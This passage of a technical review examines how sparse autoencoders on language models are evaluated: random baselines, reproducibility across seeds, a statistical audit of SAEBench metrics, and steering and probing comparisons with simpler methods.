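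The paper's summary reports that these baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL, the test of editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72). The separate scores are less uniform. These are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
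|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score of 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, and the RAVEL score of 0.73 is from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The fully frozen versions are clearly worse at reconstruction, including with JumpReLU SAEs, where they explain 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE.

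The soft-frozen SAE comes closest overall, but it is not a random control. Its directions can take the form

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, which training can choose freely. If u points along a feature, the latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, far above the 0.017 typical of random directions in Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a negligible chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent. That rules out a close match, but it leaves room for a great deal of learning.

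They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and RAVEL to 0.68. The RAVEL score is the most troubling because it barely changed even though the directions were now mostly random.

The SAE with the frozen decoder scores well on sparse probing because probing depends only on when latents fire, and this SAE's encoder trains normally. The decoder also reflects some of the structure of the data, since the researchers drew the directions used in the table from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When they drew directions uniformly, explained variance was only 0.43.

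An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to no success. At layer 19, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. The test detects almost no successful editing in any of them, so their similar scores are little evidence of whether the SAEs are equally good.

Interpretability scores separate the versions less well. On a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. When the encoder was frozen, however, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. An SAE can therefore get a high interpretability score even if its directions are badly distorted, but these results don't show that random firing patterns are as easy to describe as learned ones.

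In Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests across layers, models and baselines, the trained SAEs also did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Because each SAE had only three seeds, the non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that the trained SAEs and the baselines perform equally well.

The baselines are still useful. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three with the same data and settings as any new design, and comparing the scores on each metric separately. For example, most of the gap between a probing accuracy of 0.72 and the 0.50 expected from guessing remains when the decoder is not trained.

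### SAEs trained on untrained models

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token.

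In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for the trained and randomised versions. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison because a random model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations hardly changes its loss.

A random network can produce describable latents because it still receives real text. A given word always enters the network as the same vector, and multiplying a sparse sum of directions by a random matrix gives another sparse sum of directions. An SAE can then learn latents that fire on particular words, and such latents are easy to describe. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect dominates in language models.

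They detected the difference with a measure of how many different tokens a latent responds to. If π(v) is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token v in its strongest examples, the measure is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. Average entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but tended to stay low in randomised models. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, since the noise control had the highest values.

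One reply is that the interpretability score is accurate. If a latent fires on a single word, "this word" describes it correctly, whether or not the model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues partly accept this, saying that SAEs may faithfully interpret the simple computation that a random network performs, and an earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They claim only that an average interpretability score cannot establish that SAEs find anything more in trained models, not that SAEs fail to do so.

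Other results limit how far the finding extends. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smaller models. In work on chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest chess differs from language because concepts in language are already sparse in the text, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the record of a game.

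Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the control on GPT-2 and again found high interpretability scores for the random model. But when they retrained the SAEs from different random seeds, few of the random model's latents reappeared, while many of the trained model's did.

### How many latents survive retraining

A random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. If training always found the model's features, the seed would affect only the order of the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests this with pairs of SAEs trained from different seeds on the same data in the same order. It matches the latents in each pair one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counts a latent as shared if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity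 of at least 0.7.

SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on Pythia 160M with different random seeds, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the fraction of latents unique to one SAE. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

Latents that recurred in both SAEs had higher interpretability scores on average, but some that did not recur were also easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The closest latent in the other SAE fired on letters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss latents that an evaluator would consider good.

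Wider dictionaries and higher L0 reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. So widening an SAE can improve its reconstruction and interpretability while making its latents less reproducible.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence more finely, with 96 TopK SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Different SAE designs at similar sparsity gave these results:

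| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

Reconstruction and stability rank these SAEs in opposite orders. Longer training made TopK SAEs more stable, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. They fire less than half as often as stable ones and tend to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. To compensate for the difference in firing, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Switching off the unstable latents still changed explained variance and the model's loss much less than switching off the stable ones.

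Unstable latents are not simply noise, since together they occupy a smaller part of the activation space, and largely the same part in every run. Latents can be unstable in this way when several features share a plane, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. The researchers reproduced the effect with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 nearly always did. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model has this cause. Before dismissing a latent that fails to recur, however, an evaluator should check whether the other runs cover the same region with different directions.

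### A score for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that every evaluation should report how consistent an SAE is across seeds. Their score, PW-MCC, uses the same formula as the MCC in SynthSAEBench, with a second SAE's dictionary in place of the true features. It is 1 if two runs learn the same directions, whatever their order.

TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia 160M reached 0.80. This isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because 0.80 is an average similarity and 42% is a share above a threshold. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, the average would be 0.80 even though a quarter of the latents had no real counterpart. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings with the highest PW-MCC for each design, and they did not require the encoders to match.

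The studies disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent and standard ReLU SAEs were less so, partly because many of the ReLU latents were rarely active. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable than TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Like any other ranking, a consistency ranking should therefore be reported with context such as L0, width, reconstruction and the number of latents that rarely activate.

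Firing rates matter most for interpreting the score. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the group that fired least often to 0.96 for the group that fired most often. Pairs with more similar directions also tended to represent more similar concepts. A language model rated how closely the descriptions of matched latents agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The most similar pairs averaged 8.3, and the least similar averaged 1.7.

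SAEs can still differ between runs even when they recover the true features well. On synthetic data with 80 features, SAEs with 160 latents had an MCC of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with one another. The spare latents could represent the same features in several ways, which varied between runs. In this case, PW-MCC underestimates how well the SAEs recover the true features.

Consistency between runs can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Principal component analysis finds the same axes every time it runs on the same data, so it would score 1 without recovering any features. A low L0 poses a similar risk because it can make every run mix features into the same wrong directions. In Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, setting L0 too low reduced both consistency and recovery, but the two won't necessarily fall together in other cases.

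Retraining from a different seed is most informative when paired with a metric on which a partly random dictionary can score well. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs start from different seeds, and each has a latent that learns the same feature as fully as its limit allows. The two latents share only the learned part, so their cosine similarity is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Yet such SAEs nearly match trained ones on interpretability and RAVEL.

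The comparison works only if the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite started from the same seed. Some of the similarity that other researchers found between SAEs at neighbouring layers may therefore come from the shared seed.

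## Testing whether a difference in scores is real

When two metrics rank SAEs differently, they may be measuring different properties, or one of the rankings may be noise. Many scores depend on random choices during the evaluation, such as which latents to sample, and every SAE depends on its random initial weights. A metric can also be very precise without measuring quality. Before interpreting a disagreement, an evaluator should check how much each score varies by chance and whether better SAEs score higher.

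Chanin ran these checks on SAEBench in May 2026, starting from five requirements for a good metric:

| Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Follows true quality where it is known | On synthetic data, a better dictionary gets a lower score |
| Rises as training proceeds | A half-trained SAE beats the finished one |
| Gives repeatable scores | The same SAE gets a different score on a second run |
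| Separates different SAEs | Gaps between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuations within one |
| Ranks SAEs consistently | Changing an arbitrary setting changes the order |

No single group of SAEs can test all five, so the audit has three parts. The first scores one SAE repeatedly, the second follows SAEs through training, and the third compares scores with known features. Together, the parts cover automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses each classifier's regularisation strength by cross-validation.

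### Scoring the same SAE again

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Any spread in the scores therefore comes from the evaluation. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs with one run each, at the 95% level, is

$$\Delta_{\min}=t\,s\sqrt{2}\approx 2.78\times 1.41\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

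The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor t would be 1.96 if the true size of the noise were known, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
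| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Karvonen and colleagues zeroed 20 latents for their main TPP results. At that setting, the average score is 0.045, which is below the threshold of 0.063, so a single run could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero.

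These thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. Chanin repeated the exercise on three more public SAEs and estimates that the noise varies by up to a factor of about two. For SCR with 500 latents zeroed, however, the standard deviation was 0.007 on a Llama SAE and 0.060 on a GPT-2 SAE. Rerunning the metric a few times on the SAE being evaluated is safer.

Averaging over several runs lowers the threshold. With S runs of each SAE, it becomes

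$$\Delta_{\min}=t_{2S-2}\;s\sqrt{2/S}$$

which is 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. The audit prints 1.6s and 1.0s because it leaves out a factor of √2, and anyone using those values would accept differences that are too small. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, for example, trained SAEs scored 0.72 on one-latent probing and SAEs with frozen decoders scored 0.69. With one run each, that gap would be within the noise. With three runs each, the threshold drops to 0.020 and the gap exceeds it.

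The 95% level also applies to only one comparison. If two SAEs are equally good and an evaluator compares them on eight independent metrics, there is a 34% chance that at least one difference will appear significant.

### Scores that fall during training

For the second part, Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50, and another of each with an L0 of 100. Training ran for 1.5 billion tokens, with 28 checkpoints per SAE. Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL all improved during training.

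The results for TPP and SCR depended on how many latents the evaluator zeroed. During training, TPP rose for all four SAEs with up to ten latents zeroed and fell for all four with 50 or more. SCR also fell for all four with 50 or more, and with ten it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. For one of these two, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the run, which is three times the smallest reliable difference. TPP therefore gets worse with training only when the evaluator zeroes many latents, a condition that Chanin's summary leaves out. With ten latents zeroed, the problem with TPP is that its scores are noisy.

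Training can make an SAE worse in some respects, so a falling score does not prove that the metric is bad. For example, absorption lowers the training loss and should also lower SCR. But this would not explain SCR's failures on synthetic data, where the true features are known.

Chanin measured how well each metric separated the four SAEs by dividing the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints of one SAE, after removing that SAE's overall trend. The ratio was 14.2 for MSE, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. If scores are normally distributed, a single checkpoint at a ratio of 1.8 ranks two SAEs in the same order as their long-run averages about 84% of the time. The audit is therefore too pessimistic about automated interpretability when it describes picking a winner from a single checkpoint as roughly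 a coin flip at ratios of 2 or less.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers more often compare small changes to one design. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many inner groups, from one to four, the loss used at each step. There were three training seeds for each variant and nine usable checkpoints for each run, which gives 108 scores per metric. The audit splits the variance of these scores into three parts and calculates the share due to the variant:

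$$\text{share}=\frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}}+V_{\text{seed}}+V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

V_variant is the variance between the four variants' averages, V_seed is the variance between seeds of the same variant, and V_checkpoint is the variance within a run. In simulations of pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores in the audit had a share above 0.20: MSE, explained variance, cosine similarity, the fraction of live latents, RAVEL, and sae-probes with one and with five latents. The first three describe the same reconstruction error, so there are fewer than seven separate signals.

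| Metric | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint | Rank correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 39% | 0% | 61% | 1.00 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% | 0.67 |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% | 0.20 |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% | 0.67 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 9% | 45% | 46% | −0.20 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% | −0.33 |

For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, retraining the same variant with a different seed changed the score far more than switching variants did. A ranking based on one training run per variant would therefore mostly reflect differences between seeds.

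The result for RAVEL is weaker than it looks, because the simulation treated all 108 scores as independent even though the nine checkpoints of a run share the same starting weights. A standard F-test on the averages for each seed, calculated from the published shares, is significant at the 5% level for both sae-probes scores but not for RAVEL. The low rank correlation between seeds also suggests that the RAVEL result is weak.

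Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats pairwise statistics as dependent. It also reports every reproducibility score next to the score of a random dictionary. When computing power was limited, a dictionary could look fully trained by its reconstruction while the similarity between two runs' decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random level.

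Noise may also explain why the average rank correlation between metrics dropped from 0.44 for the four very different SAEs to 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Even within ordinary sparse probing, the rankings from one latent and from ten had a correlation of −0.4. But with only four SAEs, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 38% of the time, so this result is no reason to think the two settings measure conflicting properties.

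A claim that two SAE designs score differently has to allow for variation between training runs, which can only be measured by retraining the SAEs. A difference that exceeds the rerun threshold shows only that two particular SAEs score differently. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs from five seeds in each setting. The standard deviation of RAVEL between seeds was 0.002 to 0.009, compared with 0.001 between reruns in the audit. If the standard deviation between seeds were 0.005, the smallest reliable difference with one SAE per design would be about 0.020 instead of 0.004. Training four seeds per design would lower it to about 0.009. The extra training time is moderate for short runs, since each of the audit's Matryoshka variants took about three hours to train on one H100 graphics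 card.

### Checking scores against known features

Even a perfectly repeatable metric could measure something irrelevant. For the third part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic data with 16,384 known features, using five architectures at seven L0 values. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, enough for roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. The audit includes synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, with tasks such as predicting from a few latents whether feature 1,347 is active. It compares each metric's ranking of the SAEs with their rankings by MCC, which scores the latents' directions, and F1, which scores when the latents fire.

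| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

MCC and F1 measure different aspects of quality (the latents' directions and when they fire), so a metric passes if it follows either one. Sparse probing passes. It depends only on when latents fire, yet it follows MCC more closely than F1. A latent that fires too often lowers F1, but a probing classifier can compensate by setting its own threshold. Probing scores also saturate early. With 16 latents, accuracy for single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A near-perfect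 probing score is therefore little help in deciding which of two good SAEs is better.

TPP with ten latents was unrelated to the quality of directions, and SAEs whose latents fired more accurately tended to score lower on it. Chanin also ran TPP on features outside the 4,096 most frequent, as a control where it should not track quality, but its correlation with MCC was higher there, at 0.42. The audit suggests that TPP may be responding to mixing between features with a latent and features without one.

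SCR with ten latents would pass if correlation were the only test. The main evidence against it is its score for a perfect dictionary, which contains the 4,096 most frequent features and fires exactly when they are active. This dictionary has an MCC and F1 of 1 by construction, but it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. The audit does not establish why, but the dictionary may store the unwanted feature in one or two latents, so that zeroing ten also removes information the classifier needs.

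Small changes to the set-up also affect SCR. In a test that also included the perfect dictionary and three broken SAEs, its correlation with MCC was 0.79 when the classifiers trained on batches of 16 examples and 0.54 with batches of 64. On three altered versions of the synthetic data, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each of those correlations comes from only five SAEs, so the range is weaker evidence than the ranking of the perfect dictionary.

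### What the audit could not test

Automated interpretability and RAVEL have not been tested against known features because synthetic activations cannot support either metric. Interpretability scores require text that a language model can describe, and RAVEL requires a real model that can recall facts about cities and people. Chanin still recommends reporting both by default because they are repeatable and improve with training. Shi and colleagues point out that low noise does not show that a metric measures how well a dictionary recovers the model's features, and that partly random dictionaries score close to trained ones on both metrics.

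The audit does include a cruder check on a real SAE with 16,000 latents. It compares the original with a copy whose decoder directions are shuffled among the latents, and with a random SAE that has the same L0. These scores come from a reduced version of the tests:

| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
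| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

As expected, shuffling the decoder does not change the two scores that depend only on firing. The random SAE scores 0.694 on interpretability, close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "inactive", so scores on this test should be compared with a baseline of about 0.7.

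RAVEL clearly detects both broken SAEs, but this may be little evidence that it can rank good ones. Both score 0.29, well below the score of about 0.5 for an edit that changes nothing, which suggests that they fail mainly because they ruin the activation rather than because they mix up facts. SCR also detects both, although it misranks the perfect dictionary. According to the audit, TPP detects them too, but with three runs per SAE, the drop from 0.046 to 0.004 falls just short of the audit's own standard for a reliable difference.

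The ground-truth results also depend on one synthetic design, and the training results on one language model. Chanin left out absorption, which diagnoses a specific fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is therefore narrower than SAEBench suggested. The audit rejects two of the five metrics on which they led, SCR and TPP, but Shi and colleagues note that they still do better on absorption and RAVEL.

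### Practice since the audit

As of early December 2026, the SAEBench team does not appear to have published a formal reply to the audit or a new release that drops the two metrics. *SAE Bench*, the project page for version 0.6.0, predates the audit. It lists SCR and TPP alongside sae-probes, and advises keeping the batch size constant across SAEs because some evaluations are sensitive to it.

Researchers also continue to use both SCR and TPP. In August 2026, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* presented a higher TPP score as the sign of a better SAE. In November 2026, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* measured SCR and TPP with 2 to 100 latents zeroed, a range that includes settings at which both scores fell during training.

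In October, Vafaii and colleagues, including Chanin, instead reported only sae-probes and RAVEL from SAEBench, with averages and standard deviations over three to five training seeds. Their new method, BeFOND, has no encoder and works out which latents are active for each input in several steps. With 524,000 latents, it scored 0.789 ± 0.002 on one-latent sae-probes, compared with 0.774 ± 0.002 for a Matryoshka SAE. This 0.015 gap is about four times what chance would plausibly produce with that many seeds. A public Gemma Scope SAE of the same width scored 0.7735, too close to the Matryoshka result to rank the two.

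## Choosing between representations when metrics conflict

Even when the difference between two SAEs' scores is too large to be due to chance, the better choice can depend on what the SAE is for. Someone who runs a language model on reconstructed activations needs the reconstruction to preserve the model's predictions. Someone who wants to find every text about a concept needs a latent that fires on all of them, and someone who wants to change the model's behaviour needs a latent that has the intended effect. These users could reasonably pick different SAEs from the same table of scores.

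Steering is the best-studied test of whether one general score, such as interpretability, predicts success at all of these tasks.

### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

Steering means changing what a model writes by pushing its activations in a chosen direction. With an SAE, the user picks a latent, for example one for cakes, and adds its decoder direction v to the activation x:

$$x_{\text{steer}}=x+\alpha\,m\,v$$

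Here m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength of the push.

In a study first released in October 2025, Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five architectures and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents while the model answered ten instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

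$$\text{steering score}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so an answer that repeats "cake" and ignores the instruction earns nothing.

Wang and colleagues found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 between the SAEs' steering scores and their automated interpretability scores. This is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score in a pair also had the higher steering score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

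Two thirds of those pairs compare SAEs from different language models, a choice people rarely face. But the correlations within each model were similar, at 0.22, 0.31 and 0.46. The link was strongest in sparse SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 and −0.22 at about 520. This trend is tentative, because each L0 group has only five SAEs per model and only the correlation at 50 is statistically significant.

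Many latents barely affect the output, so the researchers also looked for those with the most influence. They amplified one latent at a time and measured the change in the model's confidence, defined as

$$\Delta C=-\log p_{\text{after}}+\log p_{\text{before}}$$

where p is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a latent raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, ΔC is −1.1. Steering only with latents that had extreme values of ΔC roughly doubled the average score on each model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B.

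The paper reports that this beats the best earlier selection method by 52.52%. That figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. The average improvement relative to the earlier method's scores is about 30%.

After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22. An SAE's average interpretability therefore barely predicts how well its most influential latents steer. The interpretability score still describes the SAE as a whole, so this result does not mean those latents are hard to interpret. The researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which may have inflated the scores and added noise to the ranking.

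### Why a description of firing need not predict an effect

A latent's effect depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers use that direction, and a description of when the latent fires covers neither. Suppose a latent fires on opening brackets and makes the model more likely to write a closing one. The description "opening brackets" would predict its firing perfectly, but amplifying the latent would produce more closing brackets.

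A latent can also be hard to explain by the contexts where it fires but easy to explain by its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write about reputation and fires where a word related to reputation is likely to come next. Describing those contexts would require approximating everything the model has computed up to that point, but a few examples make the effect on the output obvious.

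Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure a latent's input and output roles separately. They apply the model's final layer directly to the latent's direction to find the tokens it promotes. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the latent fires, and the output score measures how well they match the effect of amplifying the latent. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. The study covers only Gemma 2 models and steering with one latent at a time.

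Better descriptions can narrow the gap. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions based on the tokens a latent promotes captured its effect better than descriptions based on the texts that activate it. Combining the two kinds worked best for predicting both when a latent fires and what effect it has.

A latent may also steer weakly because it represents only part of a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour gives worse steering than necessary. Other latents steered about as well when their directions were close to that of a supervised probe, so including latents that represent other parts of the concept can help.

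### Comparisons with simpler methods

The SAE that ranks first among SAEs may still do the job worse than a simpler method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests this for concept detection, using 113 datasets and five ordinary kinds of classifier. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE-based classifiers among the options and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE-based classifier for 14 datasets, but average test performance was slightly lower than without the SAE option.

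A good description of a latent can still mislead. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 at finding the phrase "living room" in English sentences, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

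The strength of the competing method also matters. When SAE-based classifiers could use every token and ordinary classifiers could use only the last, the SAEs did better on 19.6% of the datasets tested. Adding an ordinary classifier that also used every token cut this to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

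*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods for steering Gemma 2 models. The concepts, 500 for each of four layers, came from published descriptions of SAE latents. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples. One of the simplest, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

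| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 | |

Using labels to choose the latent nearly closed the gap in detection, which suggests that poor descriptions caused much of it. Wu and colleagues also attribute the gap partly to the descriptions. The improved detection score is still only about as good as that of counting words. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, so the latent that best detects a concept is not necessarily the one that best produces it.

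Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched the latents of Gemma 2 9B SAEs to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They dropped tags that were rare and latents that had little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting.

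The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running it on the new concepts. Tags such as "baseball" are probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Easier concepts do not explain the whole result, though, because the gap between steering and prompting on the rating for including the concept mostly closed, while it stayed wide for latents with their published descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with a higher L0 steered about as well as those with an L0 of about 10. Their results show that a large dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that a typical latent does.

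In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on using SAE latents to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and new kinds of prompt, while classifiers using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts and distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected classifiers based on a few latents to cope better with new kinds of prompt, because such classifiers would have less room to learn accidental patterns.

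Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions performed worse than probes trained on the original activations, by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that mattered for the task, and a test on familiar prompts alone would hardly have revealed the loss.

The team lowered the priority of SAE research because of these results, though they did not call SAEs useless. They could not tell whether the SAEs had learned the relevant concepts badly or whether the model has no small set of concepts that defines harmful intent. If the model has no such set, even a perfect dictionary might perform worse than a linear probe on this task.

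### Finding concepts nobody has named

All of these comparisons start with a concept chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are better suited to problems where the goal is to find the concept. For example, an auditor might not know which concepts bias a model's output, and a medical researcher might not know which ones predict a patient's health. Training a supervised probe requires labels for a known concept, whereas an SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts at once.

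The studies with negative results contain some evidence for this view. While checking their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect questions instead of harmful intent. They removed such differences before running their comparison, and this also helped the linear probe.

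In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a latent for ungrammatical text exposed errors in a well-known grammar dataset. On sentences that the dataset had mislabelled, this latent was much more accurate than an ordinary classifier. Another latent revealed that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human ones more often ended with a space. The researchers later found that they could have discovered both problems by examining an ordinary classifier. SAEs may still make such problems quicker to find, because their latents often come with descriptions.

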